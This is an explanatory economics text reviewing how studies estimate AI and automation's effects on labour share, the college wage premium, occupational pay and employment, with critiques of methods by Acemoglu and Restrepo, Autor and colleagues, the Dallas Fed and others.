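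The same arithmetic limits how much AI automation could be hidden today. A rise in graduates' efficiency large enough to offset a 3% cut in the premium would add about 3.4% to TFP if σ is 1.4, and 1.3% if σ is 4. Either increase would be hard to miss if it happened in a single year, but the smaller one spread over four years is only about 0.3% a year, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

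### Displacement and the demand for graduates

A fall in the labour share doesn't show whose tasks capital took over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo related displacement and reinstatement in 44 American industries to the change in graduates' total pay relative to that of high school workers. Between 1987 and 2016, an industry with 10% more displacement had an 8% larger increase in the relative demand for graduates. Displacement alone explained about 30% of the variation between industries, which suggests that machines had mostly taken over the work of people without degrees.

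Before 1987, industries with more reinstatement from new tasks shifted towards high school workers, but afterwards they shifted towards graduates, by 7% for each 10% of reinstatement. If new tasks still favour graduates, they will offset some of AI's effect on the premium.

These regressions leave most of the rise in the demand for graduates unexplained. Displacement averaged 0.55% a year across the economy, which would raise relative demand by 0.44% a year at most. The total increase was about 2.4% a year, so displacement accounts for less than a fifth of it. Industries that automated may also have already been hiring more graduates for other reasons.

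If AI now mainly replaces graduates, relative demand for graduates should fall, rather than rise, most in industries where the labour share falls most. Testing this is more informative than looking at the graduate premium or the labour share alone. But the test needs several years of industry data, and firms renting AI would make the results harder to interpret.

### Can a lower labour share mean higher wages?

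Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that when technology lowers the labour share, it more often helps workers than hurts them. The average wage equals output per hour times the labour share, so automation raises the average wage if it raises output per hour by a larger percentage than it lowers the share.

Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above that level, a fall in the share raises wages. They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied.

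They also split real wage growth into contributions from TFP, capital deepening (more capital per hour of work) and the changing labour share. In the United States between 1954 and 2019, TFP and capital deepening accounted for most of the growth, and the falling labour share contributed about 16%. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

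These estimates depend on the logarithm of k. When the elasticity between capital and labour is one, a 1% fall in the labour share s changes the wage by

s · ln k − 1 per cent

Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, so their formula has a small extra term. They find that a 1% fall in the labour share raises American wages by 2.40%. With a labour share of about 62%, this implies that ln k is about 5.2, so k is about $180 of capital per hour of work.

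Unfortunately, ln k depends on the units. The page *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database gives capital in millions of dollars and hours in millions, so k is in dollars per hour. The table shows the effect in other units, with the same labour share and elasticity.

| Unit of capital | ln k | Effect on wages of a 1% fall in the labour share |
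|---|---|---|
| Cents | 9.8 | +5.7% |
| Dollars | 5.2 | +2.4% |
| Thousands of dollars | −1.7 | −2.0% |

Measuring capital in thousands of dollars reverses the conclusion. The falling labour share would then have reduced American wage growth by about 13% instead of adding 16%. Re-estimating the elasticity in the new units would change these numbers, but the effect would stay negative unless the elasticity fell below about 0.1.

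Even the choice of base year affects the estimate. An earlier release of the FRED series used 2017 dollars, and the current one uses 2021 dollars. If prices rose by 15% between those years, the estimate would rise from 2.40 to about 2.50, a change of more than twice the published standard error of 0.04.

The weights in the Bloom model have a similar flaw. Autor and Kausik's formula in effect assumes that one unit of capital does as much as one hour of labour in the automated tasks, so the result depends on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. The result should depend on how much money automation saves in those tasks, which k doesn't measure. The 16% figure and the claim that all twelve labour shares are too high are therefore unreliable.

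Wages can rise as the labour share falls, and this result doesn't depend on the formula above. In the model from *Unpacking Skill Bias*, TFP growth equals the sum of each group's wage growth, weighted by the group's share of output. If machines take over 5% of all workers' tasks and do them 30% more cheaply, TFP rises by 0.9% and the average wage by 1.5%, while the labour share falls from 60% to 57%. Wages rise here because firms can buy more capital at a constant unit cost. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gets a similar result from a different model, in which AI always raises output per worker and the labour share falls because output grows faster than wages.

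### Market power, bargaining and trade

The methods so far assume competitive markets. If firms gain the power to charge higher prices, the labour share falls without any automation. Suppose wages make up two-thirds of costs and firms raise their markup over cost from 10% to 15%. The labour share falls from 60.6% to 58.0%, almost twice as much as in the earlier example of AI taking over graduates' tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounting would count this fall as displacement, and they acknowledge that changes in markups or in employers' power over wages could distort their estimates.

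Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, tried to separate these causes by their effects on other economic data. They simulated a model of the economy 10,000 times with different parameters, including elasticities of substitution between capital and labour from 0.5 to 1.5, and looked for effects whose direction was almost always the same. The table shows the directions they then required four years after each change. A dash means no requirement.

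| Change | Output | Real wages | Hours worked | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers lose bargaining power | Up | Down | Up | – |
| Automation | Up | Down | Down | – |
| Firms lose market power | Up | Up | – | Down |
| Investment goods improve or become cheaper | Up | Up | – | Up |

Next, Bergholt and colleagues estimated a statistical model of these four variables with quarterly American data from 1983 to 2018. Movements that the model does not predict can be attributed to underlying causes in many ways, and the researchers kept only the attributions that matched the table. They placed no requirement on the labour share, so its response to each change was estimated rather than assumed.

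Automation accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the labour share in the short run and at least half over ten years. Firms' market power came second and became more important after 2009. Better or cheaper investment goods raised the labour share, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. Since the directions of response that the method requires hold whether this elasticity is above or below one, Bergholt and colleagues argue that the method avoids the impossibility theorem of Diamond and colleagues.

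The method identifies automation by assuming how it affects wages. If automation raises wages within four years because its productivity effect is large, the method will count it as something else, probably better investment goods. That matters for AI, since the question here is whether rising pay could hide automation. Labour-augmenting progress has no row in the table either. It usually raises output and wages, so the main version of the method mixes it with better investment goods. In an extension, Bergholt and colleagues separate TFP from investment goods by assuming that only improvements in investment goods can permanently change the relative price of those goods. Automation and market power remain the main causes of changes in the labour share in this extension.

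Globalisation and offshoring could also look like automation. Bergholt and colleagues accept that globalisation might raise output while lowering wages and hours, although they cite industry and firm-level studies in which its role is small. Acemoglu and Restrepo face a similar problem with offshoring, which takes tasks from American workers just as machines do. They found that offshoring lowered task content, but accounting for it barely changed the relationship between task content and automation.

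A large part of the fall in the labour share may come from accounting rules. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis once treated software and research as running costs and now treats them as investment, assigning all the resulting income to capital. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, as described by Bergholt and colleagues, found that reversing this change removes the entire decline since 1929. In Bergholt and colleagues' series, which begins in 1948, the same reversal cuts the downward trend by more than half. Automation remains the main cause of changes in the adjusted share, but a boom in AI software could lower the official share before the software replaces any workers.

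The four-year horizon also limits what we can learn about generative AI from this method, because the first four years after ChatGPT's release ended only in late 2026. Bergholt and colleagues needed 35 years of data to estimate their model.

### Whose tasks did capital take?

The average labour share does not show which skill group capital displaced. Suppose capital takes over tasks worth 1.4% of output. If graduates did those tasks, the graduate wage premium falls by about 3%. If other workers did them, those workers lose about 5% of their tasks and the premium rises by about 3.5%. The labour share falls by 1.4 points in both cases.

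Splitting the labour share between graduates and other workers adds no information beyond the total share, because the ratio of the two parts is the skill premium multiplied by relative hours of work, and economists already observe both.

Even with perfect data and competitive markets, the premium, the labour share and TFP provide only three equations for five unknowns: the net share of tasks each of the two groups lost, the growth in each group's efficiency, and how much money automation saved per task. A researcher who knew σ could solve for three of these by assuming a cost saving of, say, 30% and no net change in low-skill workers' tasks. But robots, warehouse systems and self-service tills make the second assumption doubtful. To find out who lost tasks, economists need data on each group. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) estimates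 the losses separately for different demographic groups.

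## What do comparisons between groups of workers show, and what do they leave out?

Some groups of workers lost much more of their work to machines than others did. If pay grew more slowly in the groups that lost more, that is evidence of displacement, and anything that raised everyone's pay by the same percentage drops out of the comparison. In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo use for this, the real wage of group g changes by

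d ln wg = (1/λ) d ln y + ((λ−1)/λ) d ln Ag − (1/λ) × (task displacement of group g)

where y is output, Ag is the group's efficiency and λ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A further term, left out here, allows for the growth of the industries in which the group works. The output term is the same for every group, so a regression of wage growth on displacement puts it in the constant. The slope then measures how much less pay grew in groups that lost more tasks.

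### Measuring who lost tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born in the United States. They compared each group's real hourly wage in 1980 and 2016. Nobody recorded which tasks each group lost, so they estimated the losses by multiplying three numbers for each industry and adding up the results:

- the share of the group's pay that came from the industry in 1980
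- the share of the group's pay in that industry that came from routine jobs, divided by the same share for all the industry's workers
- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that automation caused.

Suppose a group earns half its pay in car plants and half in an industry that didn't automate. In the plants, routine jobs provide 50% of the group's pay and 40% of all workers' pay, a ratio of 1.25. Automation has cut the plants' labour share by 20%. The group's displacement is therefore 0.5 × 1.25 × 20%, or 12.5% of its tasks.

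The calculation assumes that machines take over only routine tasks and that all groups in an industry lose their routine tasks at the same rate. These assumptions are reasonable for welding robots and payroll software but would be poor for AI systems that draft legal documents, so studies of generative AI need a different measure of exposure.

Labour shares also fall for reasons other than automation, so Acemoglu and Restrepo related the changes in 49 industries' labour shares between 1987 and 2016 to the use of industrial robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software. Use of these three technologies accounts for 45% of the variation between industries, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred measure of displacement includes only that part. This measure is stricter than their task-content accounting, which relies on a residual.

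### How much displacement explains

The table shows the slope and the share of the variation in wage growth that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to displacement. The controls are industry growth, work in manufacturing, gender and education.

| Fall in labour share used | Slope, no controls | Share explained | Slope, with controls | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole observed fall | −1.60 | 67% | −1.31 | 55% |
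| Part predicted by automation | −1.65 | 64% | −1.36 | 53% |

With a slope of −1.36, wages for the group in the car plant example would fall by about 17% relative to those of a group that lost no tasks. Real wages fell by 12% for the fifth of workers with the most displacement and rose by about 26% for the fifth with the least. The more exposed groups had not already been falling behind. Between 1950 and 1980, the slope for the same groups was −0.28, with a standard error of the same size.

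Displacement also seems to explain most of the rise in the college premium. When the regression includes education but not displacement, graduates' wages rise by 25 log points relative to those of high school workers. Adding the preferred measure of displacement cuts this to 3 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the usual kind of skill-biased progress played a minor role.

The share explained is less certain than the slope. People without degrees did most of the routine work, so education and displacement are strongly correlated. Education and the other controls already account for 76% of the variation in wage growth, and adding displacement raises this only to 83%. The slope comes mainly from comparing groups with the same education but different exposure. The 53% figure is right only if the same slope applies to the much larger differences in exposure between education levels.

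### The missing common effect

The regression cannot show whether automation made workers better or worse off. The two economies in this table would give the same estimate.

| | More exposed group | Less exposed group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | +3% | +8% | −5 points |
| Economy B | −5% | 0% | −5 points |

If the more exposed group lost 5% more of its tasks, the slope is −1 in both economies. Yet everyone's pay rises in economy A, while in economy B one group's pay falls and the other's does not rise.

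A researcher can look up whether wages rose, but it is harder to know why. In economy A, automation may have made production so much cheaper that it raised everyone's pay by 8%, more than making up for the displacement. Or automation may have had the same effects as in economy B, while unrelated progress added 8% to all wages. Automation leaves the exposed group 3% better off in the first case and 5% worse off in the second, but the regression gives a coefficient of −1 and a constant of 8% in both.

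This is also the design's main strength, because adding 8% to both groups' wages leaves the difference between them at 5 points. But in the Bloom model with fixed stocks of robots and AI, uniform progress would not cancel out completely, because it changes relative pay.

Progress that favours one group does not cancel out in comparisons between groups either, and most progress may be of this kind. Acemoglu and Restrepo doubt that any technology raises workers' productivity in all or even most tasks. Their example of a more typical improvement is satellite navigation, which helps drivers find their way but does little for, say, hairdressers.

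In the earlier example, graduates lost 4.2% of their tasks but became 10.5% more efficient, and their relative pay didn't change. In such a case, the regression's estimate of displacement is zero. If efficiency rises by half as much, the estimate is half the true effect. If the less exposed group becomes more efficient instead, the estimate is too large.

Controlling for education removes these errors only if everyone with the same education gains equally. Acemoglu and Restrepo also control for each group's pay in 1980, as a proxy for other skills, and displacement still explains about 40% of the variation in wage growth. But no such control helps if workers' gains depend on how exposed they are to automation. This is a serious problem for studies of AI, because a chatbot that takes over some of a lawyer's drafting probably also speeds up the lawyer's research.

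New tasks cause a similar error if they go mainly to the groups that lost old ones. The 2022 study leaves out new tasks, but *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) measures them alongside automation.

### From relative pay to actual pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate what automation did to actual wages by combining their measure of displacement with a model of the whole economy. The model adds the common productivity effect, shifts in demand between industries, and "ripple effects", in which displaced workers compete for other people's jobs and push down the pay for those jobs.

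Workers displaced by automation compete with other groups for jobs, which spreads the wage losses. Estimates of these ripple effects are based on wage data, assuming that groups compete more if they work in similar occupations and industries or have similar ages and education. Displacement alone would lower the real wages of white male high school graduates aged 26 to 35 by 13.3%, after allowing for the productivity gain, but their wages fall by only 5.5% because other groups share the loss. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high school diploma would have gained 2.6%, but they lose 3.3% once displaced workers compete for their jobs.

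The model's other main inputs come from outside the wage data. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cuts the cost of each task by 30%, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between tasks, 0.2 between industries and 1 between capital and labour. The table compares the model's results with what happened between 1980 and 2016.

| | Automation alone, in the model | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
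| College premium | +21% | +26% |
| Real wages of men without a high school diploma | −8% | −8% |
| Average real wage | +5% | +29% |
| TFP | +3.4% | +35% |

Automation accounts for about 80% of the rise in the college premium but only a tenth of the growth in total factor productivity. If this is right, other kinds of progress produced most productivity growth and had little effect on inequality, except perhaps at the top. They also raised average pay, although about two-thirds of the 29% rise in pay came from workers becoming better educated.

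The estimate for the average wage depends almost entirely on the assumed cost saving. Automation displaced workers from tasks worth about 10% of output, and saving 30% on those tasks raises total factor productivity by about 3%. Since workers receive roughly two-thirds of output, their average wage rises by about 5%. If automation saved only 15%, the average wage would rise by about half as much. The 30% figure comes from studies of industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data to vary it by technology. The regression on 500 groups is therefore good evidence of which groups lost relative to others, but the claim that automation slightly raised average pay depends on applying the robot figure to other technologies.

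Fan makes the same distinction in a model of occupations. Its wage equation has one term for the productivity effect, which is equal for all occupations, and another for displacement. An equal rise in pay across occupations gives nobody a reason to switch, so data on job moves don't reveal the productivity effect either. The productivity term also depends on total output growth from all causes, so a researcher using it to measure AI's effect would still need to know how much of that growth came from AI.

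The displacement term depends on which other occupations workers can move to. Fan estimates that about 40% of a change in relative demand passes into relative wages, so if demand for an occupation falls by 10% compared with others, its relative wage falls by about 4%. Movement between occupations absorbs the rest. The pass-through is high because the occupations affected by AI need similar skills to one another, as do those affected by robots. When an analyst loses work to AI, the most suitable alternatives are exposed too.

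Fan illustrates this with two cognitive occupations and two manual ones, where workers can move more easily within each pair than between pairs. With parameters chosen for simplicity, half of the demand shift passes into relative wages if AI affects both cognitive occupations, but only a quarter does if it affects one occupation in each pair. This suggests that a slope estimated from data on robots may not apply to AI, even if both take over the same number of tasks.

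### The Economic Policy Institute's objections

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, argues that automation explains little of the rise in American inequality and puts more weight on weaker unions, low minimum wages and trade policy. In 2017 it criticised an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo on robots in local labour markets. EPI called the paper's estimate "high-quality" in a press release, but Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, rejected the paper's claim about national employment because it relied on unrealistic assumptions. They objected to the same step from relative to economy-wide effects.

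EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* makes a broader case, starting with timing. The college premium grew by 1.00 log point a year between 1979 and 2000 but by only 0.13 a year between 2000 and 2019. Over the same periods, annual growth in the wage gap between workers at the 95th percentile and the median rose from 0.76 to 1.00 log points. A force that raises inequality through the college premium can't easily explain why inequality grew faster after the premium had nearly stopped rising.

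EPI also looks for direct signs of automation. Software investment grew by about 16% a year between 1995 and 2002 but only 4% a year between 2007 and 2016, and labour productivity growth fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. ITIF (2021), another think tank, adds that automation was much faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality was falling. EPI also points out that about 60% of the rise in wage inequality occurred among people with the same level of education, and that differences in education don't explain the rapid growth of pay in the top 1%.

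EPI cites nothing later than 2020 and doesn't discuss the comparison of 500 groups, which answers some of these objections. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added controls for union decline, Chinese imports, industry concentration and firms' markups, the slope stayed between −1.28 and −1.40. This is good evidence that displacement is not just a proxy for those changes, but weaker evidence that unions didn't matter. In one version, union decline accounts for 16% of the variation in wage growth, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These controls don't include the minimum wage.

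Their account is also compatible with slow productivity growth, because automation doesn't have to save much money. Their task-content accounting suggests that new tasks almost fully offset displacement in the 1950s and 1960s.

The argument from timing is harder to assess. A nearly flat college premium doesn't prove that automation was slow, and EPI itself warns that we "cannot readily deduce automation's impact from data on wages and education supply". The fall in software investment growth is better evidence because it doesn't depend on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo find similar slopes before and after 2000, but a slope measures how much each unit of displacement affects pay, not how much displacement took place.

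EPI's point about the top of the distribution still holds, since Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their model misses much of the wage growth of highly educated workers there. Their 500 groups are much finer than education levels, so they capture some of the inequality among people with the same education, but not the inequality within each group. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50–70% of the differences in wage growth between groups to displacement, not 50–70% of the whole rise in inequality.

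### Comparing firms instead of groups

Firms that automate may differ from others in ways that also affect pay. *Beyond Skills* (Mileni Munari, 2025) gives the example of a steel plant that discovers a better smelting process. The plant becomes more productive, so it expands, raises wages and buys robots. Someone comparing it with other plants might wrongly conclude that the robots had raised wages.

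Mileni Munari's solution is to look at relative pay and relative employment within each firm. Better smelting makes all of the plant's workers and machines more valuable in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much the plant needs high-skill workers relative to low-skill ones. Robots that take over low-skill tasks do change this. The percentage change in the low-skill task share is then

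−(change in the skill premium) − (1/λ) × (change in the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers)

where each change is the difference between automating firms and other firms. The two parts also correct for changes in working conditions. If robots make a factory safer, low-skill workers may accept lower pay to work there. This raises the skill premium but lowers the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers, and the two effects cancel in the formula.

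Mileni Munari's data cover 18,234 French manufacturing firms between 2003 and 2019, of which 6,746 imported industrial robots. Munari concludes that automation raised high-skill wages by 7% and low-skill wages by 5% relative to the wages of similar workers at other firms. Low-skill workers lost tasks, but their employers' costs fell and sales grew enough to more than offset this loss.

The method is more useful than these particular estimates. The low-skill gain depends on the assumption that the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers rose by 3.6%, but the published regressions give only 1.3% to 2.3%. With 1.3%, the same method gives a high-skill gain of about 1% and a small low-skill loss. The draft also puts the fall in the low-skill task share at 4% in its introduction but 13% in the later calculation.

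Even with better estimates, comparisons between groups of workers would still miss the effect that all the groups share. Automating firms take customers from their competitors, so a 5% relative gain for workers at automating firms could mean that their own pay rose or that pay elsewhere fell. The method also removes only productivity gains that help all of a firm's inputs equally. If a firm buys robots and at the same time buys better design software that makes its engineers more efficient, the formula may count the engineers' gain as a loss of low-skill tasks.

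The formula also assumes that only low-skill workers lose tasks, which would be a problem in applying it to AI. If AI took the same fraction of tasks from both groups, neither the skill premium nor the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers would change. The formula would then show no loss of tasks, even though the firm would be using more capital per worker.

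## Can wages and employment together tell automation from augmentation?

Most of the comparisons so far rely on pay. Looking at employment as well suggests a simple test. If a technology only replaces the workers in an occupation, employers want fewer of them, so pay and jobs should both fall. If it only helps them, and customers want more of what the workers now produce, pay and jobs should both rise.

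Suppose employers in one occupation want 10% fewer workers at current pay, and that each 1% fall in pay leads employers to hire 1.5% more people and 1% of workers to leave for other occupations. Pay then falls by 4%, and so does employment. Now suppose instead that employers' demand doesn't change but 10% more people become able to do the job. Pay again falls by 4%, but employment rises by 6%, so only the employment data distinguish the two cases.

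However, this distinguishes a change in the demand for workers from a change in their supply, not automation from augmentation. A technology that only helps workers can reduce demand for them. If software makes translators 10% more productive, but cheaper translations lead customers to order only 5% more, firms need about 5% fewer translators. Automation can also change the supply of workers by changing who is able to do a job.

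### What patents did to pay and jobs

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that the two kinds of technology affect demand in opposite ways. It compares the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. A patent counts as automating if it resembles the tasks workers do, as listed in a government dictionary of occupations. It counts as augmenting if it resembles the job titles within the occupation, which describe what the occupation produces. "Augmenting" here means improving or extending an occupation's output, not helping a worker with a particular task.

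A patent counts as automating if it matches an occupation's tasks, and as augmenting if it matches a job title. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matches the tasks of mail handlers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matches those of laundry workers, so both are automating. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails matches the job title "Technician, fingernail", so it is augmenting. A patent can be both, and occupations exposed to many patents of one kind tend to be exposed to many of the other.

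Autor and colleagues then compared the growth of different occupations within the same industry. Growing occupations may attract inventors, so growth could be a cause of exposure as well as a result. To deal with this, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict each occupation's later exposure. The table gives the effect of 10% more exposure, in per cent per decade. The last column adjusts pay for changes in workers' schooling, age, race and gender.

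| Kind of patent | Jobs | Total pay | Total pay, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmenting | +0.36 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Automating | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.39 |

The simple test correctly predicts the results for jobs but not for pay. Where automating patents cut jobs by 0.42%, total pay fell by only 0.34%, so average pay per job rose by about 0.08%. After the adjustment, it still rose by about 0.03%. These differences are tiny, and each estimate in the table has a standard error of about 0.1. But someone who counted a change as automation only if pay and jobs fell together would have missed most of the automation in eight decades of American data.

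Automation patents seem to have reduced employment more after 1980 than before, and augmentation patents seem to have increased it less. Autor and colleagues warn that their exposure measures aren't scaled precisely enough to settle this.

Augmenting patents may raise pay because they create new kinds of work. In 1940, people whose job titles had first appeared in that decade earned 6% more than similar workers in the same broad occupation, although this may be because more able people moved into those jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes the higher pay to the scarce expertise that new work requires. Expertise can also explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others.

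### Which part of the job does the machine take?

Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. According to *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, but their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

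Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which requires training. Fewer people can do the remaining job, so it pays more. Inventory clerks lost some of their most demanding tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking. More people can do that work, so more enter the occupation and pay falls.

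In their model, workers differ in expertise, and a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. The most demanding of these tasks therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

The table shows four combinations of pay and employment relative to other occupations. For each, it gives one explanation that fits this account and another that would produce the same pattern.

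| Pay | Jobs | Explanation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Machines take tasks, and the rest need as much expertise as before | Workers become more productive, but customers want little more output |
| Up | Up | The occupation gains new tasks | Customers want more for unrelated reasons |
| Up | Down | Machines take the routine part | Firms stop hiring low-paid beginners |
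| Down | Up | Machines take the expert part | AI makes the job easier for newcomers |

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) make slightly weaker predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Employment rises and pay stays the same or falls if the lost tasks required expertise, while pay rises and employment stays the same or falls if they were routine.

To test the theory on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't rely on pay, so they used the words in official task descriptions. Expert words are rare in ordinary writing and tend to appear in one subject, as "elasticity" does in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is weak evidence of expertise. They then compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

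When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations and its employment fell. When the number of tasks rose by 10%, pay rose by about 3% and employment rose too. Changes in expertise therefore act like changes in labour supply, while changes in the number of tasks act like changes in labour demand. Occupations that lost tasks shrank, but their pay didn't clearly fall.

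There is a great deal of variation around these averages. After allowing for the other factors, changes in expertise account for about 4% of the remaining differences in pay growth, and changes in the number of tasks account for about 2%. The word-based measure also works badly for managers and executives, whose official task descriptions include vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Among them, higher measured expertise goes with lower pay. This is a concern for studies of AI because AI affects many such jobs.

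The theory also depends on jobs staying bundled. If a firm can give the accounting clerks' remaining problems to its accountants, the clerks don't become more expert and may simply lose their jobs. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that clerks' employment may instead have fallen because productivity rose faster than the demand for bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

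Their model also implies that pay in an occupation keeps rising as machines take over more of its less expert tasks. Pay then drops suddenly when machines can do the last expert task, because anyone can then enter the occupation. Pay can therefore be rising shortly before automation lowers it. The model assumes that machines advance from the least to the most expert tasks, but AI may not follow that order.

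### A flat average in the Dallas Fed data

If AI takes over the expert part of some jobs and the routine part of others, its effects on pay may cancel out across occupations. Davis's Dallas Fed article of February 2026 appears to show this. Across 205 American occupations, exposure to AI was unrelated to wage growth after autumn 2022.

Davis then allowed the relationship to vary with each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium is 40%, but it is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis expects AI to replace textbook knowledge but not experience. Textbook tasks are the expert part of a new graduate's work but the routine part of an experienced colleague's, so AI might hurt the graduate and help the colleague.

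The next table shows how wage growth differed in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to AI.

| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth |
|---|---|
| Zero | −0.28 percentage points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 points |

The regression is linear, so these figures imply that the effect changes from negative to positive at a premium of a little under 50%. An average near zero therefore combines losses in some occupations with gains in others. Both are small compared with the overall rise in wage growth, which was about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend across all 205 occupations.

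The loss is better established than the gain, because Davis reports a confidence interval that clearly excludes zero only for the loss. But the loss is for the case in the first row, which lies at the very edge of the data. Few highly exposed occupations resemble that case, because they usually have high experience premiums. The regression also compares groups, so it leaves out any effect on pay that AI had across all occupations.

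### When average pay rises but nobody gets a raise

In Davis's industry figures, pay and employment move in opposite directions. Since late 2022, employment in computer systems design has fallen 5%, while total US employment has grown about 2.5%. Yet average weekly pay in the industry rose 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. In the 10% of industries most exposed to AI, employment fell 1% and pay rose 8.5%.

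One explanation, from Autor and Thompson's theory, is that AI took the routine work and left the experts. But average pay can also rise because lower-paid workers leave. Suppose a firm employs 20 beginners at $1,000 a week and 80 experienced workers at $2,000, an average of $1,800. If half the beginners leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises about 5%, to $1,889, even though nobody got a raise.

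Something like this has happened in exposed industries. Davis cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that the fall in employment was especially large among workers under 25, while employment of older workers did not decline. Another Dallas Fed economist, Tyler Atkinson, attributes the fall to young people struggling to find a first job, not to layoffs.

A rough calculation suggests that this composition effect explains only part of the rise in average pay in computer systems design. Suppose a tenth of the industry's workers were beginners earning half as much as everyone else, and that all the lost jobs were theirs. Average pay would rise by about 2.5%, but it actually rose by about 8.6% relative to the national average. Even if every beginner had left and firms had replaced half of them with experienced staff, average pay would have risen by only 5.3%. The rest could come from raises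 for experienced workers, a shift towards better-paid specialists, or something unrelated to AI.

The same effect could also produce much of the pattern across the 205 occupations, because Davis measures wage growth for each occupation as a whole. Suppose beginners are a fifth of every occupation, and AI exposure eliminates 1% of jobs, all of them beginners'. Average pay doesn't change in occupations where experienced workers earn the same as beginners, but it rises by 0.24% where they earn 40% more and by 0.39% where they earn 80% more. Losing slightly more than 1% of jobs would therefore create a gap of 0.48 points between the first and last rows of Davis's table, even if AI did not make experience any more valuable.

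However, losing beginners can't explain the negative effect in jobs where experience doesn't raise pay, because it doesn't change average pay there. So the −0.28 effect is better evidence that AI replaces workers than the +0.2 effect is that AI helps them. Looking at pay growth separately for beginners and experienced workers would be a useful check, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that Davis used for the experience premium cover both groups.

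Changes in the mix of workers affected average pay in earlier waves of automation too. Autor and colleagues cite evidence that shrinking occupations tend to keep their more experienced and better-paid workers, while growing ones take on less experienced and lower-paid workers. Average pay therefore understates both the harm from automation and the benefit from augmentation. Their adjustment for schooling and age corrects part of this bias, but it can't account for differences in ability between workers who look the same in a census.

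### Does the way people use AI predict their pay?

Another approach is to look at how people use AI instead of inferring it from pay and jobs. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper from the research organisation Equitable Growth, used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude. Anthropic had matched the conversations to occupational tasks and labelled how people used Claude. Handing over a whole task counts as automating use, while checking work, refining it with Claude and learning count as augmenting use.

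Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns related each occupation's use to hourly wages in 2024, controlling for job content, education, industry and demographics. Occupations with 1% more total use, automating and augmenting combined, paid 0.5% more. When they separated the two, 1% more automating use was associated with 2.3% lower pay, and 1% more augmenting use with 2.5% higher pay. They suggest that the overall figure may be small because larger, opposing effects offset each other.

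The separate figures are too large to be effects of a chatbot. Taken literally, they imply that doubling automating use while holding augmenting use constant would cut an occupation's pay by about 80%, and that doubling both would raise it by about 15%. Large coefficients with opposite signs are common when two measures rise and fall together, as these do. In practice, the regression mostly compares occupations by their mix of uses, and those with relatively more augmenting use pay better.

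The ten occupations where augmenting use of AI most exceeds automating use pay $55 an hour on average, compared with $33 for the ten at the other extreme. But the higher-paid group includes university teachers and software developers, who were well paid long before chatbots existed. The study compares pay levels in a single year, so we can't tell from it whether pay changed after people began to use AI. Well-paid work may involve more problems that people prefer to discuss with a chatbot than to hand over to it.

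The labels also describe conversations rather than labour demand. If a paralegal uses Claude to learn enough law to draft a contract, Anthropic's scheme counts this as augmenting use, even though it may reduce the demand for lawyers.

### When AI makes a task easier

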